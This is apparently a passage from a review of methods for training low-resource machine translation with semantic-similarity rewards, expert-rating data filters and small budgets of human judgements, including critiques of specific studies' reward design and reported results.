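In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Tibetan–Chinese translations for being close in meaning to a human translation. A sentence-embedding model turned each text into a vector, and the reward rose with the similarity of the two vectors. A good translation can therefore score well even if its wording differs from the human one.

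Without a check on the script, the system mixed Tibetan and Chinese, since the embedding model understands both. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for using one language consistently:

reward = 1.5 × similarity + 1 × language check

The language-consistency check is described as a hard constraint, but the formula treats it as a bonus, so a mixed-language output can score higher than a consistent one. A mixed output with a perfect similarity of 1 scores 1.5, while a consistent output with a similarity of 0.3 scores 1.45. Giving every mixed output the lowest possible reward, as in the repaired LLaMAX experiment, would be stricter.

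Reinforcement learning with the similarity reward raised BLEU from 39.5 to 45.2. Ordinary training on the same human translations reached 60.1, and its output won 59% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, against 34% for the similarity reward. However, the similarity reward better preserved the model's existing Chinese skills. The model averaged 47.0 on a Chinese reading test after reinforcement learning, compared with 41.8 after ordinary training.

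This method doesn't need human rankings, but it still needs translators, because every training sentence must have a reference translation. The study used about 95,000 references, and no people took part in its evaluation.

### A few expert ratings as a filter

Lu and colleagues had language teachers and graduate students rate a small set of translations into Chinese from Filipino, Indonesian, Lao, Burmese and Vietnamese, at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per sample. They trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to score 40,000 translated sentence pairs. Training on only the 9,126 highest-scoring pairs, rather than all 40,000, raised the average of BLEU and chrF from 15.5 to 18.2.

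The study does not include a random selection of the same size for comparison, so the effect of the expert ratings is hard to isolate. Filtering also helped unevenly, raising BLEU from 1.2 to 4.4 for Lao but only from 2.5 to 2.8 for Burmese.

The final system, which also learned from translations by commercial models, beat the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB on Filipino, Indonesian and Vietnamese. It did far worse on Lao (5.2 BLEU against 15.9) and Burmese (4.6 against 20.8). The paper reports an average gain of 9.46 BLEU points over NLLB, but that is exactly the gain for Indonesian in its main results. In those results, the new system averages 1.4 points below NLLB across the five languages.

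All these comparisons used automatic metrics. The annotators helped select the training data but never judged the finished translations. Of the low-resource studies here, only the Norwegian one had native speakers evaluate the trained model, and that study wasn't about translation.

### Spending a few hundred human judgements

The Norwegian annotators took 15 to 20 hours for 300 pairs of long answers, or three to four minutes a pair. At that rate, 500 judgements would take about 30 hours, which even a very small team can manage.

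Adding the 500 human judgements to the training data would be a poor use of them. Suppose a metric has labelled 10,000 pairs and is wrong at random on 30%. By the formula for random errors, its labels are equivalent to 1,600 correct ones, while 500 human labels with 20% errors are equivalent to 180. If the metric's errors are consistent instead, the reward model will learn them, because the metric's labels far outnumber the human ones.

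It is better to check the substitute before training on it. For the book method, annotators would compare human and machine translations without knowing which is which. A hundred pairs would usually be enough to reveal a rule that is right only half the time, as the one for French may have been. The pairs should come from the project's own texts and current system. Sorting the disagreements by type also helps, since a metric that matches human preferences on 80% of pairs overall may still miss most omissions.

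A project choosing between two substitutes should have people judge the translation pairs that the substitutes rank differently. Pairs they rank the same way don't show which substitute is better, but a few are worth including because both substitutes may be wrong.

The same judgements can then correct the substitute. A few hundred pairs are too few to train a large model from scratch, but they are enough to set the weights of a few existing scores:

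P(A preferred to B) = σ(a × metric difference + b × length difference + c × round-trip difference)

If b is clearly positive, people prefer longer translations than the other two scores would predict, perhaps because those scores don't reflect missing content. With 200 pairs, and each difference scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the weights would have a margin of error of roughly 0.3, which is small enough to detect a strong bias but not a subtle one.

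The largest share of the human judgements should go to testing the trained system, because automatic scores can miss a failure completely. With 300 judgements left, annotators can compare the system with its starting point on new texts. If 30% are ties, as in Xu and colleagues' human evaluation on WMT, the remaining 210 are enough to detect a true preference of 60% for either system.

These last judgements can also be used to validate an automatic scorer, so that later experiments need less human annotation. Samuel and colleagues trained a fluency scorer without any human rankings, teaching it to prefer corrected sentences to language learners' originals, and native sentences to copies that had been translated into English and back. On their 300 pairs, it agreed with the annotators' consensus 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than the individual annotators did (83.2%). They could then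 use it to compare many more models. A translation project could do the same, but it would need a separate check for accuracy because this scorer takes only the Norwegian text as input.
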